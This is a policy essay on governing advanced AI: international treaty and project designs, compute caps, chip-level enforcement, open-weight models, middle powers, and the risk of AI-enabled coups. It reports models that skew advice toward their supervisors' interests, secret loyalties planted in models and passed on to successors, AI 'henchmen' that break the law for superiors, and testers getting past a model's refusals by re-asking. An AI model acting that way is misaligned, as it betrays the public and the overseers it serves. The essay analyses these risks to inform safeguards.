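In return for these terms, the United States promised to negotiate a permanent agreement later. That agreement took effect on February 12, 1973, according to the United Nations Treaty Series (1981). Its voting article, reproduced by Japan's space agency, JAXA, let no member cast more than 40 percent of the votes on a board of about twenty governors. A substantive decision needed the support of either at least four governors holding two thirds of the votes or all but three governors, regardless of their share of the votes.

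| | From 1964 | From 1973 |
|---|---|---|
| American share of votes | 61 percent at first, at least 50.6 | At most 40 percent |
| Support the United States needed to pass an important decision | 12.5 more votes, or 8.5 in some cases after 60 days | At least three other governors, with two thirds of the votes in all |
| Support it needed to block one | None | Three other governors |

The United States thus gave up both its majority and its veto within nine years. It had reason to keep its promise, because everyone had expected its technological lead to shrink and it needed other countries to accept ground stations on their territory. A leader in AI might expect its advantage to grow. The interim terms of an AI project could therefore be the only ones that matter. If recursive self-improvement gave the leader a decisive strategic advantage while those terms were in force, it would have little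 reason to renegotiate them, and its partners would face Powell's commitment problem.

### An Intelsat for AGI

MacAskill drafted a treaty on this model in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share intelligence, plus four countries important to chip production: the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would hire one or more companies to build AGI and ban anyone outside the project from using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations to train a model without the project's approval.

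The United States would hold 52 percent of the shares and the other founders 15 percent between them. Countries that obeyed the limits would share another 10 percent, and new members, including companies, could buy the remaining 23 percent. Members would vote in proportion to their shares, except companies, which would have no votes. The United States could therefore make ordinary decisions alone. Major decisions, such as which values to train into the AI and when to release it, would require two thirds of the votes and the agreement of six of the nine founders.

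The requirement for six founders is a much stronger check than the two-thirds majority. If companies bought all 23 percent of the shares on sale and those shares didn't count, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 votes, or 67.5 percent, enough to reach two-thirds alone. To prevent this, countries would have to buy more than one of those 23 percentage points. The draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's note leaves out the six-founder rule, so under that text the United States might face no check on major decisions.

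MacAskill also proposes physical checks. Half the project's computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Each model's parameters would be encrypted and divided among the founders, and six founders would have to agree to unlock the model. These measures would make it harder for the US government to take over the project, but a model has to be unlocked to run, and a government that controlled the building might then be able to copy it. Because any of the nine governments could use a kill switch, an outsider could also try to shut down the data centres by threatening just one of them.

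The United States might accept such terms because it depends on its allies more than it did in 1964, when European governments considered building a rival satellite system but lacked the technology. Today the allies that supply chips and chipmaking machines could refuse to sell to an American project that excluded them. Their bargaining power would shrink if the United States learned to make the same equipment or had already bought enough chips.

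The project would initially speed up AI. MacAskill wants it to pay for training runs perhaps three to ten times larger than companies would otherwise attempt, so that it could get far ahead and then slow down at dangerous moments. Excluded countries would have to trust it to do so. China could join, though not as a founder. Countries that stopped frontier training would get cheap access to models and a promise that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, but a project with a decisive advantage could break that promise too. MacAskill accepts that the choice of founders is unjust to most of the world, and he only tentatively supports the plan. One of his main worries is that it would concentrate power more than well-regulated private companies would.

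### A partnership led by Washington

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership between the American government, its allies and leading companies that would grow in five phases. The members would first agree on a pilot and order the next generation of chips in advance. They would then build a data centre and train one frontier model, with thorough safety tests. If that worked, they would invest more, and later absorb the remaining private and national projects, perhaps by reserving the best chips for the partnership. Finally, they would seek agreements with adversaries.

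Belfield ranks this partnership above both private and purely national projects on legitimacy, safety, peacefulness, avoiding hostility and preventing misuse. It ranks second to a national project on security and last on feasibility. Much of its advantage over a national project comes from the fact that allies can learn about plans and object to them. For example, a president could not easily prepare a surprise attack with AI if several governments had to know first.

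But Belfield expects the American government to make the final decisions. Allies could raise concerns or withdraw, but would have no formal power to decide anything. The data centres would be in the United States, protected by its security agencies, so an ally that withdrew in protest would leave its money and chips behind and the project would continue. Belfield's model is the F-35 fighter, which several allies helped pay for but the United States controls. Once the project had absorbed the rival labs in its fourth phase, this version would concentrate power in Washington almost as much as a national project would.

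A shared project could become more powerful than the countries that own it, even if they have equal votes. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends an internal audit office, a risk-monitoring team separate from the people who manage the risks, and plans for responding to a takeover attempt from within. These would help against a rogue manager, but less so if the project's leaders controlled the auditors. Member governments would therefore also need their own inspectors, and AI models capable enough to check the project's work.

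### Limiting what each country builds

A cap would leave the labs separate and give no single project a monopoly. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research first to show China it was serious, then try to negotiate a joint slowdown. If China refused, American labs would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead.

The usual proposal is to limit the computing power that anyone may use to train a model. Aaron Scher and colleagues drafted such an agreement in 2025. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) examines how a similar cap might work if China and NATO members signed it. Computing power is easier to measure than capability, but a fixed cap would not stop progress, because labs would find better algorithms and data.

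Suppose that each year better algorithms cut the computing power needed for a given result to a third. After five years, a model trained at the cap would match one that would have needed 243 (3⁵) times as much computing power at the start. To hold capability steady, the signatories would have to lower the cap by the same factor. If a forbidden training run needed 100,000 chips at the start, it would need only about 400 five years later. Inspectors can find a data centre with 100,000 chips from satellite images and electricity records, but 400 chips would fit in an ordinary building. A cap is therefore easiest to verify in its first years, and works best alongside limits on research.

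A cap on each model would also favour the country with the most chips, which could use its spare chips to run AI researchers and improve its algorithms. Aarne and Petrie suggest limiting the total computing power in each country's data centres as well. Governments could verify this limit by tracking chips from the factory, without any new device. But a limit that preserved the current American advantage would face the same objection as the Baruch Plan.

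### Who would inspect?

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. It would grow out of the existing network of national AI safety institutes, first agreeing on tests and safety rules, then monitoring how well governments enforced them, and eventually inspecting data centres. Each advanced chip would have an identity number in a register, and auditors would visit random sites to confirm that the chips were there. They could also send a chip a mathematical problem without warning. A chip that failed to return the solution in time might be busy with an unreported training run.

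A separate agreement would bar countries from importing advanced chips unless the agency had certified their regulation. This would give most countries a strong reason to comply, but not China, which makes its own chips. It would also let the small group of chip-producing countries decide who could have advanced AI. Countries without chip factories would be inspected but have little influence over the rules, a complaint many non-nuclear states make about the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

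If China or the United States broke the cap, the others could impose sanctions, resume their own training or, in the extreme case, threaten sabotage. Finke assumes that great powers would keep to the agreement mainly to protect their reputations. That motive may be too weak if breaking the agreement could bring a decisive strategic advantage.

### How an agreement would end

Governments might never sign on to a cap that has no provision for ending, since most also want the benefits of better AI. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear weapons, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found that none specifies the exact conditions under which its restrictions would end because they were no longer needed. Most focus on how a dissatisfied member can leave.

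Scher and colleagues suggest that the cap could end once experts agreed that they could align superintelligence (make it reliably pursue what its makers intend), strong controls on misuse were in place, and an internationally monitored project was ready to continue cautiously. Each condition raises problems. Experts may disagree, and governments may not accept their judgment. If the project needed a particular country as a member, that country could keep the cap in force by refusing to join. Finke also considers relaxing the limits after a period without serious AI accidents, but someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause one.

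Finke proposes postponing the decision. The cap would last five years while a new organization worked out the conditions for relaxing it. If members still couldn't agree on them, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end. But with a fixed end date, companies may spend the last year preparing to race by stockpiling chips and planning their largest training runs. Capability might then jump suddenly when the agreement ends.

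A member could leave earlier, with four months' notice, if extraordinary events threatened it. Finke has in mind a country outside the agreement that acquires enough chips to reach the cap. The fastest frontier data centre so far took about four months to build, so a longer notice period could leave members bound by the agreement while an outsider caught up. But a member that planned to cheat could also use the clause by preparing its buildings in secret, giving notice, and starting training on the day it left. A rival that began building a comparable site when notice was given, and took a year to finish, would start training eight months later.

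Major powers have used treaty withdrawal clauses. Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington Naval Treaty, which had limited warships since 1922, and the United States left a treaty limiting missile defences in 2002. Notice gives the other members time to respond, but this protects them only if they can see what the departing country has and can match it.

### How a chip could enforce a limit

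Inspectors who could see everything in a data centre would also see trade secrets and perhaps military ones. To avoid this, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof case with a second, simpler processor. This processor would sit between the chip and the outside world and could monitor all the data and instructions that passed through.

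To prove that a lab had kept to a cap, the system would work roughly as follows:

1. During training, the second processor in each case counts the chip's operations.
2. It signs its count with a secret key stored inside the case, so that others can tell the count is genuine.
3. The processors exchange these counts and add them up across the whole data centre.
4. They give the inspector a signed statement that the model took less than the permitted amount, without revealing the exact figure, the data or the method.
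5. If anyone tries to open a case, it erases the key, and it can also destroy the chip.

The same device could enforce the cap by stopping any training run that reached it without a valid licence. To change the rules, the signatories would each sign an update. A chip that went too long without an update, perhaps three months, would stop working. A government that left the agreement would therefore keep its chips, but they would still follow the old rules.

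Every country would have to trust the device. Aarne and Petrie suggest that two rival blocs could each make one of the processors in a case, which would lock if the two disagreed. Inspectors from each bloc would watch the factories and take random devices apart. If they examined one in a thousand, they would have a 63 percent chance of finding at least one of 1,000 compromised devices, but only a 10 percent chance if there were 100. Cheating on a large training run would therefore be risky, because it takes thousands of chips. The inspections would offer much less protection against theft, since one compromised device may be enough to steal a model.

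In the worst case, one country would discover a flaw and keep it secret. That country could free all its own chips from the rules and then refuse to sign the update that would fix the flaw. Everyone else's chips would still obey the cap, so the agreement would give the cheating country the advantage it was supposed to prevent. Signatories could reduce this danger by letting a large majority approve security repairs, but a majority could misuse that power against a minority.

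### Protecting the country that is behind

A cap on training would not reassure a country already far behind. Aarne and Petrie describe two stronger protections that use the same chips.

One option is a mutual veto, in which each bloc's chips would need regular licences from the other blocs. A trailing country could then switch off much of the leader's computing power by withholding licences. Even if it never did so, the threat would give it leverage to ask the leader to slow down or share its technology. This resembles deterrence by sabotage, but it would not require missiles and would be more dependable, since better cyber defences or dispersed data centres would not remove the threat. However, the veto would also affect hospitals, banks and everything else that runs on AI chips, and a government could use it in an unrelated dispute, such as a crisis over Taiwan. A veto limited to large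 new training runs would be safer but harder to build.

The other protection is irrevocable access to the leader's model. The leader would encrypt its model so that it ran only on particular chips in the other country. That country could use the model privately, but could not copy the parameters or remove the safeguards. It could defend itself with AI as good as the leader's, even if relations broke down. The protection would weaken with each new model that the leader did not share, and a country with few chips could run fewer copies. The recipient also couldn't examine the model's parameters for a secret loyalty to the leader, so it would need a trusted inspector or a model of its own for comparison.

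A trailing country has reason to demand a balance of capability early, while it can still bargain. Leading countries would prefer to make a narrower promise, such as not developing technology that could defeat others' nuclear weapons, which would let them keep most of the benefits of being ahead. But nobody can list in advance every invention that might threaten a nuclear deterrent, and by the time one appeared, the trailing country would have less power to object.

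Any of these devices could also change the balance of power within a country. If the government held the keys to its companies' licences, it could shut down a lab for refusing an order, and do so much more easily than it withdrew Anthropic's models in June 2026. Requiring a court's signature as well as the executive's would make such a shutdown harder.

### What exists now

In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues described the full device as a proposal that still needed research, but some components were already in commercial use. Nvidia's AI chips could encrypt data and verify some facts about the software they were running, though not yet for work spread over many chips. Amazon was developing network hardware to encrypt traffic between its servers. Companies designed these features to protect customers from hackers. A device that had to resist the government of the country where it was installed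 would need much stronger defences.

Even if the new design worked, labs already own millions of chips without the second processor, and governments would have to register them, watch them or wait for them to become obsolete. For the first years of an agreement, inspectors would therefore rely on registers, visits, satellite images and spies. They could probably detect the largest secret training runs this way, but these methods could not support automatic vetoes or guaranteed access to a rival's model.

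### The Manchester Compact

Britain has proposed a much less demanding international agreement. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham told a parliamentary committee that countries should agree on one principle, that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) sets out this appeal. Burnham wants the G20, a group of large economies that Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026) reports that the compact would call for human intervention in AI systems to be possible, for countries to report incidents, and for safety checks to be independent.

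Burnham's argument rests partly on the state of safety research. The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026) reports a warning from Britain's AI Security Institute that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that nobody can reliably show they will work on more powerful systems. Even so, Britain plans to seek international agreement before introducing a dedicated AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). This avoids burdening British companies alone, but Britain would be asking other governments to accept rules that it has not yet written into law.

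The G20 has the advantage of including the United States, China and many countries that the allied projects would leave out. Krasodomski (2026) stresses in *How the UK should push for safer AI* that the plan needs both Washington and Beijing. But the G20 works by consensus and has no inspectors or power to punish anyone. As Burnham has described it, the compact would neither cap training nor give a trailing country access to the leader's models, so it would not directly change the balance of power.

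The compact could still prepare the way for an agreement with binding limits. The 1985 convention on protecting the ozone layer committed governments mainly to research and cooperation, and they added binding limits two years later. Finke discusses this precedent but warns that AI is moving much faster than the damage to the ozone layer did, and so favors setting limits from the start. If the compact led first to common incident reports, then to shared inspections and only later to a cap, the leading labs might be far ahead by the time the cap took effect. Britain could shorten the wait by asking the G20 to start designing the inspections in 2027, before its members have agreed on what to limit.

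## Open-weight models and the middle powers

Pacing agreements, licences and shared projects are all ways to manage a few leaders. Another approach is to spread AI so widely that nobody can monopolize it. The main way is to publish a model's weights (its parameters), so that anyone with enough chips can run and alter it. Several companies, most of them Chinese, already do this with models only months behind the best.

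### What an open-weight release gives away

Someone who downloads an open-weight model can run it privately, adapt it with their own data, and keep using it if the developer raises its prices or goes bankrupt. But the download doesn't include the means to build the next model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the full recipe for its training data. A public consortium in Switzerland published everything, including its data and training code, but its model is not among the leaders. Users of the leading open models can train them further, but they can't easily repeat the original training or correct a fault in the data. They also have to find their own chips.

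A developer that publishes a model's weights gives up control over the model. A company that sells access over the internet can watch for misuse, ban users, and repair or withdraw the model. Britain's AI Security Institute warns in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that publishing the weights ends these options permanently. The developer can still train the model to refuse harmful requests, but users can often undo that training easily.

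### How far behind the open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by taking each leading open model's score and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. Other researchers have measured the lag in hacking ability.

| What the comparison covers | Open model | Lag behind closed models |
|---|---|---|
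| Overall, December 3, 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot, China) | 93 days |
| Overall, best American model, December 3, 2026 | Ergo (Amazon) | 177 days |
| Overall, average from January to May 2026 | Best available at the time | 4 months |
| Hacking, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 (Z.ai, China) | 4–7 months |
| Hacking, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 (Z.ai, China) | 6–7 months |

The four-month average comes from Epoch AI. The July estimate for hacking comes from AISI, and the October estimate comes from Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. AISI had found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so the gap in hacking may be narrowing.

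An open model's lag grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published it on November 4. Twenty-nine days later, it was 93 days behind. If a new open model arrived every 90 days and each was 64 days behind at release, the lag would range from 64 to 154 days and average 109, which is close to Epoch's figure of four months.

The lag also looks longer on tests that developers can't prepare for. An earlier analysis, *How far behind are open models?*, put it at 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 months on private ones. Results that Amazon (2026) published with Ergo show the same pattern. On DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, Kimi K3.1 Pro beat Anthropic's Opus 5.5, 77.9 to 71.3. On tasks from Amazon's businesses that no developer could have trained on, Opus 5.5 scored 85.3 and Kimi 58.6. Ergo scored 65.4, though Amazon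 chose the tasks.

Chinese models also dominate use on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many suppliers. According to Mozilla, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter in August 2026 had open weights, and Chinese companies had built seven of those eight. These figures exclude requests that customers send directly to OpenAI or Anthropic, so they overstate the share of open models in the whole market.

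### Openness as a counterweight

The main argument for open weights is that nobody can withdraw them after release. When a US government order led Anthropic to withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, users abroad lost access overnight. The security executive Alex Stamos said companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign suppliers of open models, according to Tom's Hardware's *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. A backup helps even if nobody uses it, because a supplier that threatens to cut off a customer can then take away only its model's advantage over the open one.

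Open models also hold down prices. In AISI's hacking tests, tasks that both models could solve reliably cost $12.50 each with Anthropic's Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with DeepSeek's V4-Pro, an open model from about five months later. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that the newest open models can do many of the coding tasks on which Anthropic built its revenue. Cheap rivals limit what a leading lab can charge, but they also reduce the revenue it needs to train its next model. If the weaker American labs failed as a result, fewer companies would remain at the frontier to check each other.

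The third benefit is that researchers with the weights can inspect a model and experiment on it without the developer's permission. AISI does some of its safety research this way. However, no method can reliably find a secret loyalty in a model, even with full access to its parameters. A ministry that installs a Chinese open model is safe from having it switched off but can't be certain what it will do in a crisis. A ministry that uses an American closed model has the same uncertainty and could also have the model switched off.

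American officials worry about this dependence too. *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (Reuters, 2026) describes a plan to make companies say on their websites that they use Chinese models. It would apply to Airbnb, whose customer service agent runs on Alibaba's Qwen. *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models* (Uko, 2026) reports that an outright ban would be almost impossible to enforce, since anyone can download the model files. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), by October the government had not blacklisted any Chinese lab for copying American models and was relying on narrower steps such as bans on government purchases.

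### A research commons

Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, thinks publishing model weights is not enough. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he calls for a research commons, a public-interest institution where scientists from many universities and companies could work at the frontier without joining a private lab. The commons would need its own frontier-scale compute, access to the best models, engineers to run it, and money from governments, philanthropists and companies.

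Konwinski's example of the problem is an Anthropic policy that could silently worsen Claude's answers when a user seemed to be training a competing model. Anthropic dropped the policy after researchers objected. Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make. He also argues that secrecy is bad for safety, because medicine and aviation became safer when outsiders could find mistakes and publish them.

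Konwinski compares AI to the internet, which stayed open because its designers chose protocols that anyone could use. The comparison is weaker for compute. A million more people can use a protocol at almost no cost to its designers, but every additional experiment on a frontier model occupies chips that someone has to buy. A commons would therefore have to ration its compute, and whoever decided which projects got it would have some of the power he objects to.

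Konwinski concedes that a commons could never match the budgets of the largest labs. It could still be a useful check on them, since testing a model takes far less compute than building one. Scientists who didn't depend on a lab for their salaries could try to reproduce its safety results, search its models for hidden dispositions, and explain to a court or legislature what they had found. They would need access to the lab's strongest models, and a commons can't get that access by buying chips.

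### What openness leaves unequal

Two countries with the same model aren't equally powerful if one has more chips. Suppose one copy of the model occupies eight chips. A country with a million chips can run 125,000 copies at once, and a country with a tenth as many chips can run 12,500. The second country is far behind in contests where more copies help, such as searching for flaws in an enemy's software or running thousands of experiments. The difference matters less for checks by courts, journalists and legislatures, because a few copies of a good model can read a contract or examine a budget.

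Smaller users face the same problem. According to Slashdot's *Amazon Releases Its First Open-Weight Model 'Ergo'* (2026), Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters. At one byte each, they would fill the memory of several AI chips. Amazon has also optimized Ergo for its own chips, which it rents out. Mozilla reports that the best open model that fits on one server scores ten points below the top of a widely used index, and the best that fits on a single chip scores 23 points below. Developers surveyed by Mozilla named the cost of computing as an obstacle more often than any other.

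The true lag behind the frontier may be longer than 93 days, because Raschka notes that leading labs' unreleased models may have reached the open models' scores before any public model did. Openness also depends on the publisher. Moonshot can't recall Kimi K3.1 Pro, but it can keep its successor private. If Chinese labs took the lead, or Beijing decided that their models were too valuable to share, the supply of near-frontier open models could stop, and today's downloads would soon be obsolete.

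Open weights also affect the balance between governments and citizens, and they help both sides. Dissidents and small newspapers get an AI that no minister can switch off, and governments get one they can use without a company's permission. Anthropic could refuse to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, but no company can withhold a model that an agency already has on its own computers.

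### When attackers download the model too

Attackers get the same open-weight models as everyone else. AISI tested models on a simulated corporate network with about 20 machines and a 32-step attack that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic had released less than seven months earlier. DeepSeek's V4-Pro got less far, but a long run cost $1.19, compared with about $85 for Opus, so an attacker could make about 70 long runs for the price of one with Opus. V4-Pro occasionally refused a task in the institute's shorter tests, but the testers got past this by asking again. The simulated network had no defenders watching it, so these results overstate what the models could do against a well-guarded company.

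*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) points out that the leading labs have a commercial reason to stress such dangers, because they lose business to cheap open models. AISI is a government body with no model to sell, so its results deserve more weight.

Whether wide access is safe depends on how quickly defenders can fix flaws before open models catch up. Suppose a new closed model can find 1,000 serious flaws in common software, and defenders who get it first fix half of the remaining flaws every H months. If open models catch up after L months, attackers will find 1,000 × 2^(−L/H) flaws still unfixed.

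| How fast defenders work | Flaws left after 4 months | Flaws left after 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| Half fixed every month | 63 | 8 |
| Half fixed every 2 months | 250 | 88 |
| Half fixed every 6 months | 630 | 445 |

A large cloud company might be in the first row and a hospital with old equipment in the last. AI could move both up the table by writing and testing fixes, but the hospital still has to install them. An attacker may need only one flaw, so even the best figure in the table leaves some danger. Faster AI progress would make defense harder, because each new model would expose more flaws before defenders had fixed the last batch.

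Defending against biological weapons is slower still. If a model helped someone make a dangerous virus, health authorities would have to detect it, develop a vaccine and deliver it to billions of people, which would probably take much longer than seven months. Spreading AI widely is therefore easier to justify for coding, medicine or law than for designing pathogens. Developers could try to leave dangerous biology out of the training data, though AISI says no current approach guarantees safety.

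The two purposes of openness also conflict. A longer lag between the leader's models and open-weight ones gives defenders more time to prepare, but it widens the capability gap between the leader and everyone else. At today's pace of progress, lengthening the lag from 3 months to 7 would roughly double that gap, measured by the length of the tasks each side's models can handle.

Spreading AI therefore protects customers and small states from a supplier better than managing a few leaders does, as long as defence keeps up. It does less to restrain the leader, which keeps its unreleased models and larger supply of chips. The two approaches can be combined, with strict rules for the few strongest models and wide access to those that defenders have had time to prepare for. But defenders can prepare only if they get the closed model first, and in June Washington's order took that early access away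 from every hospital and bank outside the United States.

### Buying from one side or both

A middle power is a state with significant economic or diplomatic weight but no frontier lab comparable to those of the United States or China. In 2018 the technologist Kai-Fu Lee predicted that some countries would have to become a "vassal state" of one or the other. *Vassals vs. Rivals* (Chavez, 2023) recounts this prediction and argues that Lee underestimated how many countries would compete. Competing has since become far more expensive.

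A middle power's simplest option is to buy from one side. Chatham House describes how the United Arab Emirates, which has cheap electricity and has committed $200 billion to AI infrastructure, moved closer to Washington and will host OpenAI's first large data-centre project abroad. The Emirates get advanced chips on their own soil much sooner than they could build them. But the US government could still block new chips and models.

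Saudi Arabia deals with both the United States and China. It has set up a state-owned AI company, HUMAIN, to build Arabic models, while Huawei supports some of its government's cloud computing. A country with two suppliers can turn to one if the other cuts it off, provided its data and software are portable. But having two suppliers also gives two foreign powers a way into its systems, and one of them may demand exclusivity. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes a draft American letter that would bar members of Pax Silica, a US-led group for securing AI supply chains, from also belonging to "duplicative initiatives" whose expectations conflicted with Washington's. The immediate target was a Chinese-led organization, but the wording could also cover a group that middle powers set up for themselves.

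India and Britain show how hard it is to avoid buying AI altogether. In a 2023 index that Chavez cites, India ranked second in the world for AI talent but 59th for infrastructure. Its strategy focuses on using AI in public services. Britain accepts that it can't realistically build everything at home, and its plan combines public computing power with private data centres in Britain and capacity abroad, according to Chatham House. After the June withdrawal, Al Carns, a former British armed forces minister, called for home-grown frontier AI, but Britain would have to spend far more to get it.

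### Japan's Noetra

Japan has one of the most concrete national programmes. Noetra, a company founded by SoftBank, Sony, NEC and Honda with 44 investors, is developing open models for robots, factories and other physical work. The government programme behind it has a budget of one trillion yen, about $6.3 billion. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the budget is spread over five years, and IDC (2026) reports that 387.3 billion yen of it is for the first year.

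NVIDIA (2026) announced in July that it would help build Noetra's data centre. For comparison, *The Moonshot* (Leicht, 2026) estimates how much computing power one major American lab already has scheduled, as a guide to what a rival would need over four years.

| | Noetra's planned data centre | One American lab's scheduled build-out |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips | 27,500 | About 3 million |
| Power | 140 megawatts | 5,000–6,000 megawatts |

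Noetra would have less than 1 percent of the number of chips in Leicht's estimate. Its Rubin chips are newer, so electrical power may be the fairer comparison, and Noetra would have 2 to 3 percent as much. Tom's Hardware estimates that the racks of chips alone would cost $1.9 billion to $2.7 billion. Brookings expects five American companies to invest more than $700 billion in 2026, and the whole five-year budget equals about three days of that investment.

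Noetra isn't trying to match a frontier lab. Japan has decades of experience with industrial robots, and its factories produce data that American labs don't have. A smaller model trained on such data could be more useful in a factory than a better general model. RUSI's *Middle Powers Must Win the AI Deployment Race* similarly advises Britain and Canada to concentrate on putting AI to use. Doing so could make a country richer and harder to ignore, but the country would still need foreign models for tasks that require the strongest AI. Noetra also depends on an American company for all its main chips, which is why IDC describes it as "a sovereignty built on dependence".

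### Pooling a frontier project

A group of countries could afford more. Leicht estimates that a shared frontier lab would cost roughly $500 billion over four years, with more than half going to chips and data centres, but says these figures might be far off. Governments would pay most of the cost and own the lab, much as European governments backed the aircraft maker Airbus. Leicht expects some readers to see this as a plan and others as proof that a shared lab could never work.

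Leicht thinks the most likely founders are the European Union, Canada and Australia. Britain, Japan and South Korea might stay out because they rely on American security guarantees. Washington could also try to get a member to leave by offering it data centres and exemptions from export controls. To prevent this, Leicht would have members commit most of their money, staff and sites at the start, in a form they couldn't take back. This addresses the problem that defeated many historical coalitions, whose members made separate deals with the strongest power.

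Governments have agreed to much less. Canada and Germany launched a Sovereign Technology Alliance in February 2026 (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). In July the EU invited bids for up to seven large AI data centres, with up to €10 billion of public money and at least €20 billion from investors. Brookings expects the first to open around mid-2028. If the length of tasks that the best models can do keeps doubling every 3.6 months, it will by then be about 40 times what it is today.

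Brookings therefore recommends that Europe, Japan and South Korea share only what needs scale, such as large training runs, and build their own applications on top. They would use foreign open models where that was safe, and concentrate on hospitals, power grids and railways, where buyers care about who controls the system. Governments could guarantee demand through their own purchasing. EU public bodies buy about €2 trillion of goods and services a year, 200 times the public money in the data-centre tender. The plan would give the group an industry that could survive a cut-off, though others would still build the most advanced models.

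### Bargaining with what they control

Middle powers also supply things the leaders need. The Netherlands makes the machines that print the finest circuits, Japan makes chip materials and equipment, and South Korea makes much of the fast memory in AI chips. The Gulf states have energy and capital, and Europe and India have large markets.

These assets differ in strength. A country with a monopoly, like the Netherlands, can bargain alone. South Korea has an American competitor in memory, so a threat to withhold it would be less effective. A large market is useful only if its members agree on the conditions for entry. The United States also has leverage over these countries. Its rules already cover some foreign machines that use American technology, and it could answer a threat by restricting chips, raising tariffs or weakening its security commitments.

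For these reasons Brookings advises against using supplies as a weapon and hopes that mutual dependence will make both sides more careful. Leicht doubts that this dependence restrains the current American administration. He says that the June order arose from domestic cybersecurity concerns and that officials never seriously considered its effect on allies. A threat of retaliation can deter a government from harming its allies deliberately, but not from harming them through inattention.

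Rights that applied automatically would better protect middle powers. They could offer long-term supplies of machines, memory or electricity in exchange for a notice period before any cut-off and a copy of each leading model that would keep running on chips in their own countries. Six months' notice would give a hospital time to move to an open model. Middle powers have the most reason to ask for these rights now, while the leaders still need what they sell.

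## Armed forces and civil services that run on AI

Middle powers can bargain with the leaders in AI because the leaders need what middle powers sell. Soldiers, officials and engineers have similar leverage over their own rulers, who need their work. A president who wants to shut down a legislature needs people to fly the helicopters, guard the doors and find the legislators, and any of these people can refuse. This check is easy to overlook because they seldom have to use it, but AI could remove it by doing their work.

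### How martial law failed in South Korea

On December 3, 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly, which could end martial law by a majority vote. Diritti Comparati's *Failed Self-Coup Attempt in South Korea* reports that two scholars have added the case to their database of coups as an attempted self-coup, in which a sitting leader tries to seize more power.

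Won (2025), in *The Professional Duty to Resist Unlawful Orders*, describes the people who refused to help impose martial law. At 22:46, Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused to let helicopters carrying troops cross Seoul's airspace because nobody would clearly explain the purpose of the flight. He refused twice more, and the helicopters reached the Assembly at 23:40, about 40 minutes late. At 01:02 the Assembly voted to end martial law, so the troops had 82 minutes to prevent the vote instead of about two hours.

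Another colonel had orders to bring the legislators out of the building but told his troops to wait on the far side of a bridge. Seven military lawyers objected to a plan to seize the election commission's servers. The deputy head of the intelligence service ignored a direct order from Yoon to help arrest politicians. The Diplomat's *The Martial Law Crisis* (2025) adds that a brigade commander kept live ammunition away from his soldiers.

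These refusals weren't the only reason Yoon failed. Citizens helped barricade the Assembly, and legislators broke through a blockade of soldiers and police to vote, as Kim (2026) reports in *South Korea's Supreme Court upholds prison sentence for Yoon*. The plan was also crude, and field commanders received orders as vague as "occupy the National Assembly". Many people cooperated, including the national police chief, who sent officers to the Assembly but did not carry out the arrests. A better-prepared president might have succeeded. But people doing ordinary jobs gave the legislators the time they needed to gather.

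### Three ways AI could replace cooperation

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025).

The most obvious risk is AI that is openly loyal to an office-holder. Armies expect obedience, so a government might design military AI to follow the chain of command, with the president at the top. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan et al., 2025) calls AI agents that would break the law for their superiors "AI henchmen". The threat of prison can deter a human official from breaking the law, but not an AI henchman, which obeys the law only when breaking it might get its superior into trouble.

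AI can favour its supervisor even if nobody tells it to. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) tested eight frontier models on investment decisions, changing only the two sentences of their instructions that said whether they reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. The models' recommendations shifted towards the supervisor's personal interests. Giving biased investment advice is very different from helping with a coup, but a government could accidentally create the same kind of reporting relationship.

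Second, a company's chief executive, a president or a foreign spy agency could plant a secret loyalty in a model that an army or ministry uses. If that model helped train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on to them. The army or ministry might not discover the loyalty until a crisis, when it most needed the model to obey.

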